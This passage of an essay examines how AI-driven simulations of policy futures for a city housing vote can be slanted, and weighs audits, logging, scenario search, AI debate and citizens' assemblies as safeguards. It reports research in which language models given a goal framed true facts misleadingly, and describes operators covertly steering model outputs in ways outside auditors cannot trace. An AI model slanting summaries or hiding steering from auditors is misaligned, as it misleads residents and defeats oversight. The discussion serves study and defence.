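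These demands are reasonable, but nobody has tested whether they would change what selectors do. Luo and colleagues' questions for the reports don't cover runs that were never displayed, so a city should add the log. Even independent validators can't check the forecasts for the losing plan. Residents also need an answer to their objection before they vote, so an appeal can't take a year.

### What models do with true facts when they have a goal

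A council could display all eight housing futures, and an AI system could still write a slanted summary of them. Tests of AI honesty often miss this kind of slant. For example, under the grading instructions in *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026), steering and omission do not count as false claims.

*JANUS* (Giannouris, Kabir and Ananiadou, 2026) tested for slant directly. It used 160 decisions in eight fields, such as a family's choice of health insurance, each with three facts in favour and three against. Twelve versions of language models summarised the facts twice, first with neutral instructions and then in a role, such as an enrolment specialist whose employer wanted more families to sign up. The facts came in the same order both times, and nobody told the models to mislead.

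The researchers compared the two summaries on several measures:

- Selection is the share of favourable facts included minus the share of unfavourable ones.
- Emphasis is the difference in how much of the text goes to each side.
- Ordering is how often a favourable fact comes before an unfavourable one.
- Framing is the average tone on a scale from −1 to 1, where 1 favours the goal.

The table shows how much four of the models changed when they had a goal.

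| Model | Selection | Emphasis | Ordering | Framing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.20 |
| DeepSeek v4, with reasoning | 0.00 | 0.07 | 0.17 | 0.30 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.09 | 0.23 |
| Qwen3 32B, with reasoning | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.21 |

All twelve models framed the facts more favourably, by 0.20 on average, and eleven clearly moved favourable facts closer to the start. They seldom left out unfavourable facts; the share included fell only from 99.6% to 98.5%. The number of original figures that went missing also changed little. For example, one model described the insurance plan's yearly limit of $8,900 on what a family might have to pay as "just $8,900", and called the plan's refusal to cover most outside doctors an "emergency safety net".

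Two people then compared 50 pairs of summaries without knowing which instructions had produced them. In the 25 pairs with the highest distortion scores, they judged the summary whose instructions included a goal more misleading 56% of the time, compared with 14% in the 25 pairs with the lowest scores. So the scores measure something readers notice, though there were only two readers and the comparison left out pairs with middling scores.

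JANUS doesn't show that AI systems rarely omit things, because its six short facts fit easily into a summary and a model has little reason to drop any. A preview drawn from 20,000 runs has to leave out nearly all of them, and JANUS doesn't test how a model with a goal would choose which to show. It does suggest that checking whether every important fact appears somewhere will miss much of the slant. In two small models, the framing effect fell by almost two thirds when Giannouris and colleagues added an instruction to cover every fact and not soften or amplify any. But a selector who wants the slant can leave that instruction out.

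### What outsiders can trace

Camargo (2026), in *The Invisible Editorial Layer*, proves that somebody who sees only a model's answers can't tell whether a slant came from training or from adjustments made as the model picked each word, provided the unadjusted model could have produced the same words. Suppose a model would call the compact plan's buildings "towers" in 30% of its answers. An operator who prefers the edge plan can raise this to 60% by adjusting the probabilities each time the model picks a word, without retraining it or giving it any instructions. Another company could reach the same 60% through training alone.

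An outsider can still detect the slant by asking mirrored questions many times, or by comparing the city's guide with a reference copy of the model. But the outsider can't tell whether the slant comes from the model's training, hidden instructions, the documents the guide looked up or an adjustment like the one above, so the operator and the developer can each blame the other. The settings could also change from week to week or from user to user, so auditors would need to test the guide throughout the campaign and from accounts like those of ordinary residents. Camargo argues that a major company could steer its answers in this way, but has no evidence that any does.

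Access to a model's inner workings helps auditors find bias. In *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors* (2026), tests that altered models' internal signals found substantial bias in credit scoring and court decisions, where tests of inputs and outputs often found little. For credit scoring, the input-output tests did reveal the bias once they used men's and women's names instead of stating the person's gender, so a better test of this kind can sometimes make up for missing access.

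Camargo suggests that operators could use secure hardware to produce a signed record of the model, settings and code that ran at a given time. The record would show whether the city used the settings it declared, but people would still have to judge whether those settings were fair. A city can withdraw a slanted guide without knowing what caused the slant, but it needs to know the cause to fix the guide or hold anyone responsible.

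### Who has a right to look

European law gives outsiders some access, but mostly to very large systems. Under the Digital Services Act, online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the European Union must pay for a yearly independent audit and give approved researchers data to study risks such as harm to elections. A city's housing simulator will never have that many users, so these rules won't cover it. The Act also requires platforms to explain the main factors behind their recommendations, and Camargo proposes a similar duty for the hidden settings that shape a chatbot's answers.

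The EU's AI Act lets regulators see the documentation, data and, if necessary, source code of AI systems classed as high-risk. It doesn't give residents or opposing campaigns the same access. Freedom-of-information laws let people request records from many public bodies, but these laws usually have exceptions for trade secrets, and a council can't release runs that its contractor never saved. If residents want a log of the runs, the council will probably have to require one in its contract.

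AI companies publish some evidence about how even-handed their models are on politics. In October 2025 OpenAI described a test with about 500 questions on 100 topics. One of its five measures was whether an answer covers only one side when several are legitimate. A month later Anthropic published a test with 1,350 pairs of requests from opposite political sides, and released what others need to run it. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 was even-handed in 94% of pairs and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro in 97%.

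Both companies chose their own topics and used language models as graders. Paired tests also can't detect an omission that affects both sides equally, so a model that never mentions office conversions to supporters of either housing plan could get a perfect score.

### Cost, secrecy and narrow audits

An auditor can estimate the flip rate to within about five percentage points by running a random sample of 400 combinations of assumptions. Testing every combination would take 1,024 runs for ten uncertain assumptions with two settings each, and more than a million for twenty. Paying a second team will often cost more than the computing, so a city might save full audits for decisions that are hard to reverse.

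Companies will also want to protect their secrets, and some secrecy is justified. Luo and colleagues point out that a simulation of a crowd at a large event could help an attacker as well as an emergency planner. In such cases a trusted auditor could see everything and publish only the flip rates and the omissions that matter. The company could also publish a digital fingerprint of its log, a short code that would no longer match the log if anyone edited it later.

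An auditor may certify a preview with a slanted selection of futures. All eight housing futures could be accurate and fairly displayed, and residents could take "audited" to mean that nothing important is missing. Auditors may also rely on the people they are supposed to check. The head of Britain's statistics regulator told MPs in the Omicron hearing that the regulator had not followed cases through to see how doctors record causes of death, and had relied on the statistics office's own published documents for assurance. A certificate should therefore state which plans and assumptions the auditor never examined, and supporters of every plan should be able to add futures to the reference set before the runs begin.

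Logging can even discourage selectors from looking for bad news. A developer who suspects that a site floods can't hide a flood simulation once it is in the log, so the developer's safest choice is not to run one. The log would then be complete and accurate but contain nothing about floods. The city can prevent this by requiring certain runs, such as a flood simulation for every plan near the river, but only for dangers that somebody has already thought of.

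## Searching for missing futures and sharing control over the choice

A city can require a flood simulation for every plan near the river because flooding is a known danger. To find dangers nobody has listed, it can have a computer search thousands of combinations of assumptions for the ones that ruin a plan. It can also give people outside the council a say in what the simulator runs and what the display shows. Both safeguards change who or what selects the futures, whereas an audit checks the selection afterward.

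### Finding the conditions that make a plan fail

Researchers at RAND, an American research institute, developed a method for this kind of search called robust decision making. Lempert, Popper and colleagues (2013), in *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions*, describe it as running the usual analysis backwards. Instead of predicting the future and choosing a plan to suit it, analysts start with a plan and look for futures in which it fails:

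1. The people involved in the decision agree on a plan to test, on what counts as success and on which assumptions are uncertain.
2. Analysts run a model hundreds or thousands of times with different assumptions.
3. They mark every run in which the plan misses its goals.
4. An algorithm looks for the few conditions that best separate the failures from the successes. Analysts call this step scenario discovery.
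5. Everyone looks at the resulting scenarios and either changes the plan or compares it with alternatives, and the cycle starts again.

In 2005, the Inland Empire Utilities Agency, a water supplier in Southern California, wrote a long-range plan without considering climate change. RAND's analysts later tested the plan in 200 cases with different climates, costs and rates of progress on water recycling. The agency counted the plan as a failure if its total cost, including the cost of shortages, was at least 20% above the original best estimate, which happened in about 120 cases. The high costs came from a combination of three of the six assumptions that varied: at least 10% less precipitation, at least 3% less water soaking into the ground, and a larger effect of climate change on imported water than expected. A designer imagining a dry future might have changed only the rainfall and concluded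 that the plan would work. The agency decided to check the plan against events every five years and to add more recycling and storage, which cut the failures to 25.

The method can also expose an untested assumption. In 2007 the US Congress was debating whether to renew a federal guarantee for terrorism insurance. The Congressional Budget Office and the Treasury had both estimated that renewal would cost taxpayers money, assuming that Congress would pay nothing to uninsured property owners after a large attack. RAND varied that assumption along with 16 others and found that the guarantee saved taxpayers money at almost any other level of compensation. Congress renewed the guarantee, and Lempert and colleagues say the analysis contributed significantly to the debate, though that is RAND's assessment of its own work.

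In a preview, scenario discovery would replace the designer's hunch about which bad future to show, but somebody would still have to decide how to describe the failures. Lempert grades a description by its coverage (the share of all failures that fit it), its density (the share of the futures fitting it that are failures) and how easy it is to understand. In the worked audit's eight housing futures, the compact plan fails in four, meaning it costs households more than the edge plan. This happens whenever at least two of three conditions hold: fewer people move to the city, building costs rise, or more people work from home. The description "fewer people move to the city" fits four futures, three of which are failures, so its coverage and density are both 75%. Adding "and building costs rise" narrows the description to two futures, both failures, which raises its density to 100% but lowers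 its coverage to 50%. A council that likes the compact plan would prefer the longer description, because two conditions together sound less likely than one.

Analysts also have a choice of algorithms. In *Taxonomy of purposes, methods, and recommendations for vulnerability analysis*, Bonham, Kasprzyk and Zagona (2025) compare them on accuracy, flexibility and ease of interpretation, and advise matching the method to the purpose. Experts interviewed for *Evaluating simulation-derived scenarios for effective decision support* (Parker, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2015) found traditional scenarios easier to understand and better for working out the scope of a decision, but thought computed scenarios contained more relevant information and were more useful for choosing between options. A city could therefore introduce the subject with a written story and use computed scenarios to compare the plans.

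Like an audit, the search covers only what the analysts allow to vary. Its results also depend on how they define failure. If the water agency had tolerated larger overruns, fewer of its cases would have counted as failures.

### Choosing a few futures that differ

Showing only futures in which policies fail would be as one-sided as showing only futures in which they succeed. Carlsen, Lempert and colleagues (2016), in *Choosing small sets of policy-relevant scenarios by combining vulnerability and diversity approaches*, therefore look for a small set of scenarios that shows where policies fail and also covers a wide range of futures.

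A simple way to measure diversity is to count the assumptions on which two futures differ. Suppose the council can show four of the eight housing futures and wants them as far apart as possible. Its best choice is a set in which every pair differs on two of the three assumptions, and there are exactly two such sets.

| Futures shown | Monthly savings under the compact plan | Average saving | Compact plan cheaper in |
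|---|---|---|---|
| No changes, and each combination of two changes | €40, −€5, −€10, −€15 | €2.50 | 1 of 4 |
| Each single change, and all three changes together | €20, €15, €10, −€35 | €2.50 | 3 of 4 |

Both sets have the same average saving as the full eight futures. But residents who count how often each plan is cheaper will favour the edge plan after seeing one set and the compact plan after seeing the other. The council could follow a strict rule about diversity and still decide which plan looks better. To prevent this, the display could state that the compact plan is cheaper in four of the eight futures, whichever set it shows.

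With more assumptions, nobody can compare all the possible sets by hand. Twenty uncertain factors with three levels each give about 3.5 billion combinations. *Identifying and visualizing a diverse set of plausible scenarios for strategic planning* (2021) describes a method that filters this many combinations down to a small, diverse set, using judgements about which developments are consistent with each other. Steinmann, Verstegen and colleagues (2025), in *Scenario search*, look for sets that are diverse, plausible and comprehensive. Their method beat three older ones on a well-known simulation of how neighbourhoods become segregated. That simulation is much simpler than a city's housing market, so the method still needs to be tested on a more complex case.

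Carlsen, Eriksson and Dreborg found in *Systematic exploration of scenario spaces* that the storylines behind the IPCC's emissions scenarios could have been more diverse. Carlsen, Talebian and colleagues (2024) later studied six global scenario sets in *Diversity in global environmental scenario sets*. They judged the diversity to be relatively good, but warned that adding scenarios to cover more possibilities can also add redundant ones.

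### Rival AI systems

An AI version of this search could give each option its own critic. One system would earn a reward for finding a future in which the compact plan does badly compared with the edge plan, and another for finding the reverse. A third could look for options that nobody had simulated, such as converting the empty offices. The critics would only propose ideas, and the city would run them all through the same simulator to get the results. A critic trained on text about thousands of other cities might identify a danger that no local planner had listed. No city seems to have tried this yet, so the evidence comes from related tests.

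Critics like these would give residents too gloomy a picture. In the example with four futures, the critic of plan A would pick the flood, where plan A does 23 points worse than plan B. The critic of plan B would pick one of the other futures, where plan B does 7 points worse. Residents who averaged the two futures would give plan A −5 points, but its true average is 2.5. The distortion grows as the disaster becomes rarer. If the flood had a probability of 10%, plan A would average 7 points and plan B 3, but the critics would still choose the same two futures. Residents therefore need to see each future's probability, or at least the share of runs that resemble it.

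Whoever instructs the critics can also influence how severe the imagined disasters are. In *LLM-Generated Counterfactual Stress Scenarios for Portfolio Risk Simulation via Hybrid Prompt-RAG Pipeline*, Soleimani (2025) used 30 versions of a prompt to ask two language models for severe economic scenarios for the G7 countries. The version of the prompt explained more of the variation in severity than any other factor. Removing the suggested severity ranges from the prompt made GPT-5.6-luna's recessions 1.6 percentage points milder. How severe a story sounded was only weakly related to its numbers, so a frightening story could accompany a mild downturn. Soleimani recommends that people set the severity and use the models to write the story and suggest which industries would suffer.

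Critics can also produce far-fetched futures faster than anyone can read them. Suppose they propose 1,000 futures, of which 10 deserve attention, and a judge of plausibility accepts 90% of those 10 and 5% of the rest. The judge then passes 9 good futures and about 50 bad ones, so only about 15% of what residents see is worth their time. Automatic checks for format and coherence don't solve this problem, because a coherent scenario can still be wildly unlikely. Soleimani's first filter, which checked for both, rejected only 2 of GPT-5.6-luna's 840 scenarios.

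An AI judge would be cheap to run, but it might reject the most valuable futures. *Thinking Fast, Thinking Wrong* (2026) reports that language models systematically fail on counter-intuitive findings from policy research. Critics are supposed to find futures that surprise planners, and a judge with this weakness would reject some of those futures. Expert judges have a related problem. For example, the committee that approved the climate pathway RCP2.6 checked its logic and calculations but not whether it was socially plausible.

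### What tests of AI debate show

The critics could also argue in front of residents. Researchers proposed a technique called AI debate in 2018 for supervising advanced systems. Two AI systems defend opposing answers, and a person or a weaker AI decides between them. Supporters of the technique expect lying convincingly to be harder than refuting a lie.

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) tested this with claims about Covid-19 and people who held either mainstream or sceptical views. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) used claims about little-known technologies. Both studies compared debate with a single AI adviser that argued for the right answer half the time. The table shows how often the judges were correct.

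| Study | Judge | Format | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues | people | debate | 63.2% | 70.1% |
| Rahman and colleagues | people | single adviser | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| Carro and colleagues | people | debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Carro and colleagues | people | single adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Carro and colleagues | GPT-5.2 | debate | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| Carro and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 4 | debate | 85.3% | 78.9% |
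| Carro and colleagues | Gemma-3-4B | debate | 72.3% | 47.5% |

The single adviser resembles someone who selects futures without a rival. In the Covid-19 study, only 49% of people who started with the right answer still had it after the adviser argued for the wrong one. Debate did better overall, but among sceptics its advantage over the adviser was smaller and not statistically significant (69.0% against 64.3%). In the technology study, people who watched a debate improved by 16 points but were still wrong more than 40% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They had also started well below the group with an adviser, so they had more room to improve.

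Among the AI judges, Claude Sonnet 4's decline could be chance, but Gemma's was large and statistically significant. A city that automates the judging as well as the arguing could end up worse informed than before. The problem may also grow with time. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites a comparison of four contests between a weaker overseer and a stronger system. Debate worked best, but in all four the overseer's success rate fell as the system it oversaw got stronger.

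All of these claims had a right answer, whereas residents who compare a quiet street with a sociable one are deciding what they value. An earlier study, *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025), had models debate 145 moral dilemmas and other questions of opinion before an AI judge. The models were more persuasive when they defended positions they already favoured. If every available model leans towards growth, for example, a critic attacking the growth plan may be less persuasive. The judge also favoured whoever spoke second when the speakers took turns, so rival critics should submit their futures at the same time.

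Rivals that run on the same model can share blind spots. Suppose each critic has a 30% chance of overlooking a danger. If their oversights are independent, both will miss it 9% of the time, but if they share every blind spot, both will miss it 30% of the time. Carro and colleagues' 2026 study used copies of Claude Opus 4.5 as both debaters, so it didn't test how much different models would add. Results from the study's panels of AI judges suggest that variety helps. After discussing a debate, panels of seven different judges improved from 58.3% to 64.3% correct, while panels of seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 50.9% to 48.1%. The varied panels also had different personas, so the mix of models may not explain all of the difference.

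Combining several people's votes after a debate, with more weight given to confident votes, raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%. Discussion between the human judges did not improve it further. To judge plausibility, a city might ask a few dozen residents and experts to rate each proposed future independently, then publish the spread of their ratings.

### Letting the public choose scenarios and measures

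The other safeguard is to give more people control, for example by asking the public what to simulate and what to measure. Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues (2026) built a method around this idea in *Informing AI Policy Assessment using Large-Scale Simulation of Interventions*. GPT-4 wrote short stories about three harms that AI could do through the media: political manipulation, unemployment and sensationalism. Members of the public rated the stories and proposed remedies, such as requiring news publishers to be open about their use of AI.

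For political manipulation there were 31 remedies, which can combine in about two billion ways. A search program started with random combinations, kept the ones that scored well and recombined them. Each combination got this score:

score = α × reduction in harm − β × total cost + γ × average public support.

To estimate how much the remedies would reduce harm, the researchers had a language model rewrite the stories with the remedies in force. Another model, which they had adjusted to match public ratings, judged how bad the new versions were. The researchers estimated the costs themselves. The weights α, β and γ strongly affected the program's recommendations.

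| Weight on harm | Weight on cost | Weight on public support | Average number of remedies |
|---|---|---|---|
| one third | one third | one third | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 11 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 3 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 7 |
| 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 2 |

Barnett and colleagues present this as an advantage, because anyone can see the weights and argue about them. But equal weights aren't neutral, because the formula itself favours short lists. It adds up the remedies' costs but averages their public support, so each extra remedy makes a package more expensive, and adding a second popular remedy can't raise the package's support above that of the most popular one alone.

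The public also had less control than the method suggests. The researchers chose the harms and could veto remedies as unworkable. They vetoed 9 of the 31 remedies for political manipulation, including one that would have required social media companies to label posts made with AI. The researchers considered this technically impossible, but a single veto was enough to exclude a remedy. GPT-4 wrote the stories, and Barnett and colleagues acknowledge that people might have had more creative ideas after reading more complex stories by human writers. The original raters hardly agreed on the stories' seriousness, with an average reliability of 0.07 where 1 is perfect, so an average rating reflects few raters' views well.

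A city could go further and ask residents to write the futures themselves, while the simulator supplies the numbers. Someone who has spent a summer in a top-floor flat may describe a problem with heat that no planner thought of. A city could afford the search, which costs $60 to $180 and takes a couple of days per run. But Barnett and colleagues haven't yet tried it with policymakers, and their participants weren't a representative sample.

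### Rival institutions and adjustable settings

A city can also pay for competing previews. The three Dutch planning bureaus show how a second institution can add measures that the first leaves out, and the Bariloche model shows that a second institution can ask an entirely different question. The theory of rival selectors implies that an opposition group would need access to the city's data and simulator as well as money.

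Adjustable settings let each resident choose which futures to see. In the flood example, a resident could move a slider for the probability of a flood and see plan A lose its lead at about 23%. This is a good way to learn which assumptions matter, but people can also move the slider until their favourite plan wins, which is a private form of results shopping.

The designer still decides which sliders exist, how far they move and where they start. The starting position probably matters most, because many people never change a default. In 2001 Brigitte Madrian and Dennis Shea studied an American company that had begun enrolling new employees in its pension plan automatically. A large share of those employees kept both the contribution rate and the investment fund the company had picked. Instead of setting a default, the designer could require residents to enter their own estimate before the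 preview shows any result, though some would give up at that point.

### Assemblies that set their own questions

A citizens' assembly is a group of people, chosen largely by lot, who hear evidence, discuss an issue and make recommendations. An assembly could choose the futures and measures for a preview, and its members would have weeks to learn what the simulator can do.

Politicians usually set the question for a citizens' assembly. In 2020, committees of the British parliament asked Climate Assembly UK how the country should reach net zero emissions by 2050, so the target date was already fixed. Ireland's Constitutional Convention, which met from 2012 to 2014, had more freedom. Parliament gave it eight subjects and it chose two more, one of which was economic, social and cultural rights. The government held no referendum on either of those two. Choosing the subjects matters less if someone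 else decides which recommendations to act on.

Studies of past assemblies found less steering than critics feared. Patrick Fournier and colleagues examined three assemblies on electoral reform in Canada and the Netherlands, and in 2011 reported little sign that organisers or staff had pushed members towards a particular system. Louis-Gaëtan Giraudet and colleagues observed the French climate convention of 2019 and 2020, in which 150 citizens worked closely with experts and organisers. They concluded in 2022 that the steering bodies had contributed significantly without taking away the citizens' freedom of choice. They also found that the proposals won little support from the wider public.

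These studies can't rule out a subtler influence, because nobody ran the same assembly again with different experts. The organisers of German "planning cells" put the same question to several panels of about 25 people. A city could do this too and assign speakers to the panels at random. If panels that heard different hydrologists and economists chose similar futures, the speakers probably had little influence on the choice.

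Discussion may also weaken one kind of agenda control. In a 2013 study of deliberative polls, Christian List and colleagues reported that people's rankings became easier to arrange along a single line after discussion, especially on less salient issues. Rankings that fit a single line can't form the voting cycles that let a chair choose the winner. But the briefing materials may have suggested that line, which would give their writers the power the chair lost.

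### Who picks the people who pick?

If an assembly chooses the futures, somebody has to choose the assembly, and if a committee does that, somebody has to choose the committee. This regress never reaches a neutral person, but adding steps can still weaken control because each one makes the result harder to predict. A mayor who picks four futures directly knows what residents will see, while one who sets the rules of a lottery, whose winners then pick the futures, can only guess. Simulated populations may weaken this protection, since a mayor could use one to estimate which futures each kind of assembly would choose. There are three common ways to stop the regress, and each has a drawback.

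**Random selection** picks panel members by chance, but only from those who agree to take part. Climate Assembly UK sent 30,000 invitations, and fewer than 2,000 people volunteered. The organisers then had to decide which characteristics to balance, such as age and views on climate change. Small panels can also miss minorities. If 5% of residents live in buildings that the compact plan would tear down, a random panel of 12 has a 54% chance of including none of them, compared with less than 1% for a panel of 100. The preview can stay the same length if the panel has a fixed number of futures to choose, but the process takes longer. A panel that compromises may also choose four mild futures that don't show clearly what is at stake.

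**Rotation** prevents one group from controlling the choice for long. The German-speaking Community of Belgium has had a permanent citizens' council since 2019. Its 24 members, drawn by lot from people who have served in the Community's assemblies, choose the topics for new assemblies. They serve for 18 months, and a third of the seats change every six months. Rotation also doesn't lengthen a preview. But new members may depend on permanent staff to tell them what is possible. Each group may also want different measures, which would make it hard for residents to compare one year's preview with the next, as it was for Dutch voters when the definition of poverty changed.

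**A right to add a future** lets any large enough group bypass the selector. A Swiss popular initiative needs 100,000 signatures, and the committee behind it can write its own arguments for the booklet the government sends to every voter. Officials can change or reject the text only on narrow grounds, such as when it is defamatory, obviously untrue or too long. A right like this is the strongest protection against a future missing from a preview, provided enough people know about the danger to sign.

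This right makes the preview longer. If each resident can support only one addition and a group needs 5% of residents, at most 20 futures can be added, which would take 40 minutes to watch at two minutes each. A 1% threshold allows 100 additions, which would take more than three hours. The Belgian council considers any proposal with 100 signatures. In a community of roughly 80,000 people, that could mean up to 800 proposals, so the council still has to choose among them and the regress starts again. A high threshold keeps the preview short but excludes the people most likely to need the right, such as the 5% whose homes would be torn down under the compact plan.

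Groups could also misuse the right to add futures. Supporters of plan A could submit three slightly different sunny futures to make the flood look less likely. The city could merge additions that differ in only one minor assumption, but somebody would have to decide what counts as minor. Letting groups add measures as well as futures would protect people whose objection isn't about money, though a table with 15 measures is harder to read than one with 4.

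### Too many previews to watch

Long previews lose viewers. In the experiment with letters from 2050, almost a third of the parents didn't read both futures. More choice can also put people off, though it doesn't always. In 2000, Sheena Iyengar and Mark Lepper found that shoppers were much more likely to buy jam after seeing 6 varieties than after seeing 24. Ten years later, Benjamin Scheibehenne and colleagues combined 50 experiments on this effect, known as choice overload, and found an average close to zero. In 2015, Alexander Chernev and colleagues concluded that choice overload does occur under certain conditions, including when the options are complex and when people don't know what they prefer. Both conditions apply when a resident is using a preview to work out what to want.

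People who can't watch every preview may choose the ones they already agree with. William Hart and colleagues combined 91 studies in 2009 and found that people were almost twice as likely to choose information that agreed with their views as information that didn't. If supporters of each housing plan published a preview and every resident watched only one, about two thirds of residents with an opinion would watch their own side's, so the previews would confirm more opinions than they tested. In 2001, Eva Jonas and colleagues found that this bias was stronger when people chose articles one at a time than when they chose from a full list at the start, so a city should at least list all the previews on one page.

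It could also combine the rival futures in a single display, since people can evidently learn from the other side but won't usually seek it out. In a September 2020 experiment, David Broockman and Joshua Kalla paid regular Fox News viewers to watch CNN instead for a month. The viewers learned things that Fox had covered less and changed some of their views, but most went back to Fox when the payments stopped.

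The city could keep the display short by collecting futures from everyone and showing each resident a random few. No selector could then steer the vote as a whole, though individual residents might still get a misleading sample. In the flood example, a resident who sees two of the four futures has a one-in-two chance of seeing the flood. Residents who compare averages will choose plan B if they see the flood and plan A if they don't, so the vote would split evenly, even though plan B has the better true average. Showing three futures would raise plan B's share to three quarters, but would make the display 50% longer for every resident.
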